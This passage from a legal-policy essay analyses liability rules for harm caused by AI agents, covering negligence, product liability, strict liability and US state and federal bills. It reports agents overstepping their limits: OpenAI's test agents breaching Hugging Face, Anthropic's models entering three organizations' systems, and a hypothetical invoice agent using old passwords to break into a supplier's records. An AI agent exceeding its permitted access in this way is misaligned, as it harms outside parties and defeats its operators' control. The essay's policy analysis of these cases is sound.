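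A liability law that applies only when a company sells or releases a model would not cover harm caused during internal testing. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes closer to covering it, because the bill applies to companies that use a model themselves and doesn't require the victim to be a customer. But product liability traditionally concerns products that someone has sold or supplied, and the bill has no express rule for unreleased models. A legislature that wants to cover internal testing should say so in the text.

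A victim can sue for negligence even if no sale took place. The victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which could become easier as incidents accumulate, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Incidents have accumulated quickly. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed.

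### Hacking law and the Hawley–Murphy bill

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. Victims can also sue for damages under the Act, but only if someone has violated it, and its central offenses require intentional access without authorization.

One provision covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. They cite a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him.

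But that man released his program deliberately, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet. Even the provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, still found no clear answer in October.

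The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced that month, would amend the statute so that victims and prosecutors no longer depend on the agent's intent. It has separate tests for the two kinds of company, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

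Both would face criminal penalties as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be about whether its sandboxes and monitoring were reasonable safeguards. In the invoice case, the timber supplier would probably have a better claim against the developer than against the accounting firm, which never expected its agent to break into anything.

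One weakness of the operator's test is that a firm that never tests its agent may never learn what the agent will do. The accounting firm controls the agent's access to email and passwords, so it should have a reason to investigate, and applying "should have known" to operators as well would give it one. Roll Call reported a more symmetrical summary from Hawley, who wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "Reckless design" also sounds harder to prove than a failure to use reasonable safeguards, so the final wording will matter.

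The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that defames a competitor. At the September hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested that victims of AI cyberattacks should be able to sue both developers and deployers. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, however, focuses on developers, as Wu describes it.

The bill may not have been formally introduced. Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's press release that day, carried by Targeted News Service, only announced it. The next day, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* of plans to introduce it. Either way, if Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again.

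### Crimes committed by users

Nobody told the invoice agent or OpenAI's agents to attack outsiders, but users can also ask an AI to help commit a crime. 葉 reports that at the same hearing, a security executive described an attacker whom an AI model had guided into a water utility's control network, with more than 2,800 attempts to use login credentials.

In its National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, the White House advised against state laws that make developers pay for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The framework does not bind the states unless Congress turns it into law.

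There is a good argument that developers should not be liable for crimes their users commit. The criminal chose to commit the crime, and a general-purpose tool will always have some criminal users. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) notes the established principle that companies are not liable for what others do with their legally marketed products. Courts may also treat a user's request as an abnormal use of the product, a defense that The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) proposes for developers whose customers break securities law. And if developers had to pay for every crime, they might refuse legitimate requests from security researchers.

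But criminals are often impossible to find or too poor to pay. The developer may be the only party that can both prevent the harm and compensate the victim. Suppose the developer could prevent $10 million of fraud a year with a monitoring system that costs $2 million. If the law gave it complete immunity for users' crimes, liability would give it no reason to build the system.

A user's conduct is also hard to separate from the developer's design, because an AI system's output depends on both. Tran discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager who killed himself after months of manipulative conversations with a chatbot, which the claim treated as a defectively designed product. She expects later cases to be less clear, and warns that states may avoid broad duties, such as continuous monitoring, if developers can argue that these duties punish them for what users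 do. Since monitoring is part of supervision, a broad federal shield for developers could discourage precautions that liability is supposed to encourage.

A better rule would hold the developer responsible only if it failed to take reasonable precautions against misuse it could foresee. The Future of Life Institute's bill moves toward this rule by having courts consider whether a model's safeguards were reasonably robust against attempts to get around them. A developer would have a weak defense if it had ignored repeated reports about the water utility's attacker, and a stronger one if the attacker had deceived it with a new and ingenious trick. The attacker would be liable in both cases.

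### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. After that, the developer can't monitor users, switch the model off or correct every copy of it. Users can also remove its safety training.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that the models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Amodei doubts this, according to 葉. 葉 also reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorism and biological weapons.

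The developer's last chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the model, when it can test the model with its safeguards removed, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish. Under the institute's bill, a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" is not a substantial alteration, so the developer remains the manufacturer even after a user strips out the safety training. If another frontier developer builds on the model, both count as manufacturers.

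This gives companies a strong reason to test before they publish, but it can also expose them to liability for decisions they can't reverse. The bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. A company that published weights three years earlier could not recall them or add safeguards to the copies. Limiting the bill to models released after it takes effect would remove this problem without weakening the incentive to test future models.

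Liability for developers also does little if the developer is abroad and an American court can't collect from it. If the accounting firm switched to a foreign open-weight model to save money, the timber supplier would have to seek damages from the firm or its cloud host. The deployer should bear more of the responsibility in such cases, since it chose the model and is the only company in the chain that can supervise the agent. Joint and several liability would let the supplier recover its whole loss from the accounting firm. The firm would then have to weigh the savings from a cheaper model against the risk of paying all the damages itself.

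## Choosing the liability rule

Even if the accounting firm is the right company for the timber supplier to sue, it may not have to pay. That depends on the liability rule, which determines what the supplier must prove and what a court will ask about supervision.

| Rule | What the court asks | What the supplier must prove, besides its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Was it unreasonable to run the agent unsupervised? | The firm owed it a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused the loss |
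| Product liability | Was a supervised version a reasonable alternative design? | The agent is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the loss |
| Strict liability | Did the agent cause the harm? | The agent caused the loss |

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about missing supervision, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. The man who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that it is careless to leave out a precaution if

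B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss it would cause. He concluded that the owner should have had an attendant on the barge during working hours in daylight.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists multiply the loss (L) by how much the precaution reduces its probability. For the invoice agent, human approval costs $1 million a year and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm (3% × $50 million), so a court that applied the formula would find it negligent to run the agent unsupervised. If approval prevented only $500,000 of expected harm, running the agent without it would be reasonable, and the supplier would lose its case.

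Judges rarely give jurors the formula. They ask them what a reasonably prudent person would have done. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) explains that under this standard, companies can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique but don't have to adopt cutting-edge research. The accounting firm would struggle to explain why nobody approved large payments, since businesses have long required a second signature for them. It could more easily defend not using an experimental program that looks for warning signs inside the model.

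### Industry custom

A company can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Hand established this in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs would have received weather warnings if they had had working radios, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, the accounting firm could be negligent even if no other firm had people approve its agent's payments.

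Industry custom is more helpful to victims. Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). If most payment services adopted human approval, a firm without it would have a weak defense.

Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and they accept the methods of a minority school. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better than ordinary reasonable care, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about them. He expects it to make AI experts explain their customs in court, and he would still hold them liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But if a sizable minority of firms ran payment agents unsupervised, the accounting firm could cite them in its defense. The standard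 would then excuse practices that companies adopted while rushing to sell their first agents.

### The invoice agent under negligence

Assume that courts treat approval as reasonable care and always find a firm negligent without it. A firm that uses approval then owes nothing, even if the remaining 1% risk leads to an accident. Without approval, it expects to pay its payment share of $2 million a year. It gains from approval if

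payment share × $2 million > $1 million,

so the share must be above one half. Under strict liability, it had to be above two thirds.

| Payment share | Yearly cost without approval, either rule | With approval, negligence | With approval, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.50 million |
| 0.6 | $1.20 million | $1.00 million | $1.30 million |
| 0.5 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.25 million |
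| 0.3 | $0.60 million | $1.00 million | $1.15 million |

A firm that pays for a 0.6 share of the harm would supervise its agent under negligence but not under strict liability. Approval prevents $1.5 million of expected harm and leaves $0.5 million. Under strict liability, the firm pays its share of the remaining $0.5 million even if it was careful, so approval saves it only its share of the $1.5 million. Under negligence, the firm also avoids paying its share of the $0.5 million if it requires approval.

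Victims bear this remaining harm. If a careful reviewer made an honest mistake and the agent then damaged the supplier's records, the supplier would receive nothing. Since the firm doesn't pay for such accidents, it can charge too little for its service and run too many agents, as in Shavell's taxi example.

The extra incentive disappears if courts accept a weaker precaution than approval. Suppose a court is satisfied with a weekly review of the agent's activity, which costs $100,000 a year and comes too late to prevent any of these losses. The firm can then avoid all liability by paying for the review. Adding approval would cost another $1 million and save the firm nothing, so it won't supervise risky actions even if its payment share is 1. Under strict liability, the same firm would save $500,000 a year by introducing approval.

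Negligence therefore encourages supervision more strongly than strict liability if courts insist on supervision, and hardly at all if they don't.

### Product liability

For the invoice agent, an alternative design might hold every risky action until a person approves it. The supplier would need to show that the accounting firm could have sold this version at the time and that it would probably have prevented the loss. The court would then weigh the costs and benefits of the change, much as in the Hand formula. If a design with approval passes this test, the firm owes nothing for the accidents that still occur, so approval again pays once its share exceeds one half.

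A design claim concerns the product as the maker built it, and a customer may use it differently. Suppose the firm sold the agent as software that customers run themselves, with an approval screen they could switch off. If a customer switched it off and harm followed, the firm could argue that its design was safe and that the customer caused the harm. The rule would encourage the firm to make the screen hard to bypass, but the customer would still have to employ someone to read it.

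The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would apply product liability to AI throughout the United States. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee published treats AI systems as products and counts financial injury as harm, so the supplier could claim for its lost business. Unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable", the victim must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. A court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviors, which would make it hard for the firm to argue that nobody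 had designed its agent to use old passwords.

The bill also makes a developer strictly liable for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it took "all possible care". This provision doesn't mention an alternative design, so victims might use it to avoid the harder proof that the design provision requires. Courts would have to decide whether to allow this, unless Congress stated what makes a system defective under each provision.

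The bill does less to make deployers supervise their agents. It holds a deployer liable as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is before the court and able to pay. A business that bought a finished agent and left it running unsupervised would usually avoid liability under the bill, though it might still face a negligence claim under state law. The accounting firm probably wouldn't avoid it, because the firm built the agent and the bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer.

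If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. This gives deployers a reason to buy from developers that can pay. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. This would help past victims, but it can't undo companies' past failures to take precautions.

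### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to prove that a better design existed, although a safer rival product would help the case. Courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

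Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can be liable for defects the updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep watching a system it has already sold. The directive also helps victims obtain evidence from the company.

But only natural persons can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data that they don't use for any professional purpose. The timber supplier is a company, its billing records are professional data, and most of its loss is lost business, so it would have no claim under the directive. It would have to rely on the ordinary law of the country concerned, which may require it to prove fault. A private person might have a claim under the directive if an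 agent destroyed their family photographs.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the supplier only has to show that the accounting firm's agent caused the damage. The firm therefore has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have required, whether or not they involve people.

Legislators can decide how much harm such a rule should cover. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers took all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Assembly members introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and a first committee approved it two weeks later. By mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. It still has to pass both chambers and reach the governor.

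The bill covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and both their developers and the businesses that distribute them. But the provider's duty concerns injuries to users, so the timber supplier could not rely on it. The duty also would not necessarily lead to human supervision, because no company could have people approve millions of replies a day. A provider would more likely monitor conversations automatically, bring in staff for the most worrying ones, or limit what the chatbot discusses.

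Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is closer to a negligence rule. Giella reports that it would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation if they fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give companies a defense if they made reasonable efforts.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* reserves strict liability for disasters. The institute published this model bill, known as the ARCH Act, in July 2026. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, and make their developers pay without proof of fault if a model causes any of the following:

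- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) explains in a summary of the bill that victims would not have to prove a defect, a requirement it considers a significant hurdle in product liability cases.

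The invoice agent would normally fall far below these thresholds. Even 100 firms running it unsupervised would cause only about $200 million of harm in an average year, and much of that would be lost business rather than property damage. The infrastructure threshold is less predictable because it has no figure. An agent that stopped a large bank's payments for a day might cross it.

A threshold also creates odd results for harms close to it. Deaths from separate accidents count toward the total, so the families of the first 99 people might have no claim under the act until a 100th person died. A developer would be strictly liable for $1.01 billion in property damage, but if the damage were $990 million, victims would have to prove negligence or a defect. Lawmakers could soften this by easing the burden of proof as harm increases.

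The bill exempts deployers, cloud hosts and users, so it would give them no new reason to supervise. A developer that feared a disaster might require supervision in its contracts. The accounting firm would remain liable under any other law that applies, such as negligence.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

The ARCH Act follows a position Weil has defended in his own work. He wants courts to treat the training and deployment of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Ramakrishnan lists him among many scholars who would replace much of negligence with a stricter rule.

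According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, the activity's value to society, and whether it is common. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the harm could be enormous, which supports Weil's position. The models' benefits count against it. The effect of reasonable care is harder to judge. The Hugging Face breach shows that testing such models is dangerous, but an ordinary precaution, disconnecting one service from the internet, might have prevented it.

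Judges seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges also usually refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage, but the company that sold it the dynamite usually isn't. An AI developer could argue that it is like the dynamite seller once a customer runs its model. Weil's rule is therefore more likely to come from a legislature than from a court.

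Even if Weil is right about frontier development, his argument doesn't extend to every use of a frontier model. In the example, human approval removes three quarters of the invoice agent's risk, so reasonable care does help there.

### Whether courts would look beyond known precautions

Weil also objects that courts examine too little in negligence suits. He expects them to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a system with certain high-level features at all. Strict liability would make the company consider that decision too, because it would pay for any resulting harm.

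Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can cover more cases than product liability, including risky use of a model inside the company, poor protection against theft, open-source releases, and handing a dangerous model to the wrong customer. Product liability would miss many of these because there may be no sale and no defect. The duty to take reasonable care applies to almost any activity that could foreseeably injure people, so he considers it a better fit for models that can act as advisers, tools or agents in many fields.

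These positions are partly compatible, since a court may be able to examine a release decision and still be reluctant to condemn it. Choi's account of reasonable care partly supports Weil, because it would not require developers to use cutting-edge research. The professional standard that Choi favors would make it even harder for a court to condemn a practice that many developers share.

Weil's objection has little force for the invoice agent because human approval is a familiar precaution. The objection matters more for the developer's decision to train a model that is good at hacking. No established custom determines when such a model is too dangerous to build, so a jury would have little to compare the decision with.

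### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for the harm its model does to outsiders but can't charge them for the benefits they receive. Under a negligence rule, courts can consider these benefits when they decide what reasonable care requires.

Suppose a developer could earn $10 million by releasing a model that finds security flaws. Safer software would be worth $40 million to other people, but criminals would use the model to cause $15 million of harm despite reasonable safeguards. Under strict liability for that harm, the developer would lose $5 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself and society would miss a net benefit of $35 million. Under negligence, the developer would release the model because it wouldn't be liable for harm that occurred despite reasonable safeguards.

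If outsiders gain only $2 million, however, releasing the model would make society $3 million worse off. Strict liability would still stop the release, but negligence would stop it only if the court was willing to call the release itself unreasonable, and Weil doubts it would be.

Weil thinks people exaggerate the danger to innovation. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for its harms. This is plausible for products whose value customers will pay for, but less convincing for a tool whose benefits go mostly to people who never buy it. A government could, however, subsidize such a tool and keep strict liability. In the invoice example, most of the benefit goes to paying clients, so Ramakrishnan's objection is weaker there than for security research.

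### Proving fault after a malfunction

So far, the supplier could prove negligence whenever the accounting firm had skipped approval. In reality, it might fail to find out what precautions the firm took, or be unable to pay an expert to explain why they were inadequate. Suppose courts find an unsupervised firm negligent in only 60% of the cases that victims bring. Here the payment share reflects only the firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit. Approval then pays if

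payment share × 0.6 × $2 million > $1 million,

so the share must exceed 0.83, which is worse than under strict liability. Negligence keeps its advantage in this example only if victims of unsupervised firms win more than 75% of the time.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to make fault easier to prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find its developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The supplier, for example, could rely on the agent's break-in to its billing system. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful, and in a stronger version of the doctrine it would have to prove this.

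If a similar inference applied to the accounting firm and raised the supplier's chance of success from 60% to 90%, the threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. But juries might also blame careful firms. If they did so in 20% of the accidents that happened despite approval, the threshold would rise to 0.59. If careful firms always lost, the rule would amount to strict liability, and the threshold would return to two thirds. The doctrine therefore works best if a careful firm can realistically show its care, for example with a log of what its reviewers saw and decided.

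The supplier also needs to owe a duty of care that covers financial losses. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to avoid releasing agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Deleting another company's records would be an example. He prefers this to making developers automatically liable for their models' "torts", as employers are for their employees', because it is hard to say what would count as a tort by a machine.

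Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped draft, starts from the same comparison with human conduct but doesn't require negligence. As Weil describes it, the developer would be liable when the victim proves that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort requires a certain state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it whenever the same behavior would justify that conclusion about a person.

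Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine and the Rhode Island bill would both help the timber supplier, but only the doctrine lets a developer escape liability by convincing the jury that it took care. The bill also requires the supplier to show that the accounting firm could not have foreseen the agent's behavior. If the firm could have foreseen it, the supplier has to sue the firm instead.

Representative Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is still a discussion draft. She released it on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. A bill can make third parties' lawsuits easier by creating a duty to avoid financial loss, by relaxing the proof of fault, or by removing the fault requirement. Only the last would make a careful developer pay, so anyone assessing the final text should check which of these it does.

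Lawmakers can also rule out particular excuses. Ramakrishnan notes that California already prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and the ARCH Act contains a similar rule. Choi thinks the excuse would usually fail anyway, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is responsible for that choice. Even with the excuse barred, the supplier would still have to establish negligence, using either evidence that someone took too little care or a doctrine that lets the jury infer it.

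### Attention to the people who build AI

Choi defends negligence for a different reason, which is that it makes courts examine how people designed, tested, released and maintained the system. In the supplier's case, a court might ask who decided to give the agent access to old emails and whether anybody had objected. Product liability focuses on the product and strict liability on the harm, which Choi thinks lets engineers distance themselves from the damage their work causes.

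Individual engineers wouldn't usually pay, because employers share liability for negligent acts that their employees commit at work. The accounting firm would therefore have a reason to supervise its engineers as well as its agent. Choi warns that companies might try to avoid this liability by giving work to independent contractors. He also considers treating AI developers as professionals, like doctors. The usual limits on claims for lost money don't apply to malpractice, but professionals mostly owe their duties to clients, so a malpractice rule might not help the timber supplier.

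Choi is skeptical of strict liability because it relies on developers knowing how to reduce harm at a reasonable cost. The threat of damages makes developers use that knowledge if they have it, but he argues that strict liability only penalizes those who don't. Weil would answer that the threat also gives them a reason to learn how to reduce harm, and that a company that can't make a system safe enough to cover its damages shouldn't release it. Choi accepts that strict liability is the right choice for people who think AI isn't ready for public release.

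A legislature can use different rules for different decisions. It could apply negligence to companies that run agents, where familiar precautions exist, and strict liability to frontier developers whose models cause disasters. The ARCH Act would permit this combination because it leaves negligence claims in place. Under negligence, the accounting firm would have the stronger incentive to supervise, but only if it knew before an accident that a court would expect human approval.

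## Turning responsibility into safety standards

The second claim in the argument for liability is that written standards appear once companies have to answer for harm. The accounting firm could learn in advance from such a standard that a court will expect human approval. Courts can take a standard from a safety statute or from an industry's usual practice. Companies can ask for written rules so that they know what they might owe, and lawmakers can offer lower liability to those that comply.

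So far, American states have mainly required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Their laws contain very little about how safe a system must be or how people should supervise it.

### Safety statutes as evidence of negligence

American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence if it causes the kind of accident the statute was meant to prevent. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required was negligent in itself. The rule is weaker in some states. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut it, and Illinois treats the violation only as evidence of negligence. Under the European Product Liability Directive, courts similarly presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that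 occurred.

Three states have statutes on frontier models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, provides for the reporting of critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar publication and reporting duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and these start in 2028.

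Victims can't sue under any of these statutes because only the state attorneys general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They might still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use a violation as evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, seems to allow this. It creates no private right to sue but does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

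The timber supplier would gain little from this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute in a single incident to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A court would probably not see a $200,000 loss as the kind of harm the legislature had in mind.

The developer also writes much of the standard. Illinois can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company that promises to have people watch every agent during testing can be fined if it doesn't. A company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" faces much less risk of a fine. The law therefore encourages developers to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

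### Industry practice and companies' requests for rules

Published frameworks can also help victims who rely on industry custom. If four large developers tested their models' ability to break into other systems before giving them internet access and a fifth didn't, a victim's lawyer could show a jury all five frameworks. The Illinois amendment requires each framework to explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". These explanations could eventually show courts clearly what careful developers do. Frameworks will be less useful against deployers such as the accounting firm, which don't have to publish anything.

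Some companies have asked for written rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. This fits the prediction that companies facing liability want clear standards, but the two companies may have had other reasons. A developer might support a moderate state law in the hope that Congress will copy it and spare the industry fifty different state laws. SB 315 also leaves liability unchanged, so it does little to make a company's exposure more predictable.

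OpenAI's position on another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is harder to interpret. The bill would protect developers from liability for catastrophes. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described OpenAI's support as a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. According to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has since called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it never backed the liability shield.

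Companies are less enthusiastic about rules that let outsiders judge their work. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to a federal draft with tougher audits. Aguirre complains that AI companies say they favor reasonable regulation but oppose nearly every specific proposal. He cites SB 1047, an earlier California bill that most of them opposed, though he considers it undemanding.

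### Lower liability in exchange for compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), bill SB 3444, would give AI developers immunity in exchange for paperwork. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

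To earn this protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys itself. But because the duty to follow the protocol ends at release, a developer could apparently neglect this monitoring and keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless.

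A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill doesn't require the agency to be satisfied with what it finds.

The immunity covers only the largest disasters. A merely careless developer could owe damages if its agent caused $900 million of property damage through a cyberattack, but nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. The ARCH Act does the opposite by making liability strict above $1 billion. SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

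The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, explain its known weaknesses, and keep this information up to date. The bill would not protect reckless developers. Professionals would remain responsible for checking the AI's advice, so they would still have a reason to supervise it. But developers would have less reason to correct a flaw once they had disclosed it. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

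### What compliance should be worth

Lawmakers who write a standard have to decide what happens when a company meets it and still causes harm. They have three main options.

- **A minimum.** The company can still be liable if reasonable care required more. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker over a warning label that the federal regulator had approved.
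- **A presumption of care.** The company wins unless the victim shows that the standard was not enough. Texas has a rule like this for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. A victim can overcome it by proving that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.
- **A full defense.** The company owes nothing. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) came close to this by blocking most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review.

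The choice matters most when a company knows about a danger that the standard doesn't cover. Suppose a standard requires the accounting firm to have people approve its agent's payments. Even with these approvals, there is a 1% chance each year of a $50 million loss. The firm notices in its logs that the agent has been opening old emails containing passwords. Blocking this would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance of the loss to 0.4%, which would prevent $300,000 of expected harm a year.

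Under negligence, a court would expect the firm to block the passwords. Assume the firm pays in full whenever a court finds it careless, and owes nothing if it blocks them.

| Effect of meeting the standard | Expected yearly damages if the firm ignores the danger | Will it spend $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $500,000 | Yes |
| Presumption of care, which victims overcome 40% of the time | $200,000 | Yes |
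| Presumption of care, which victims overcome 10% of the time | $50,000 | No |
| Full defense | $0 | No |

With a full defense, the firm saves $100,000 and other people suffer $300,000 of additional expected harm. With a presumption, the result depends on whether victims can find out what the firm knew. The firm blocks the passwords only if victims would win more than 20% of the time.

These numbers support treating the standard as a minimum, as Illinois did in SB 315. California's legislature hinted at a similar view in its findings for SB 53, where it wrote that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

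But this option undermines the second claim, that companies want standards so they can know how much care is enough. If the standard is only a minimum, the accounting firm could comply fully and still lose in court. Making compliance a full defense would give the firm the certainty it wants, but would remove its reason to do more than the standard requires.

A presumption is a reasonable compromise if victims can overcome it by showing that the company knew, or should have known, about the further danger. If only actual knowledge counted, the company would be better off not reading its logs. SB 3444 has a version of this problem. A developer that discovers a grave danger and releases the model anyway risks a finding of recklessness, while one whose tests were too weak to reveal the danger may keep its immunity.

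### Federal bills and European standards

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would require outside auditors to judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor at least twice a year. The auditor would assess whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also override some state laws on AI development for three years, possibly including the three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great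 American AI Act* (2026).

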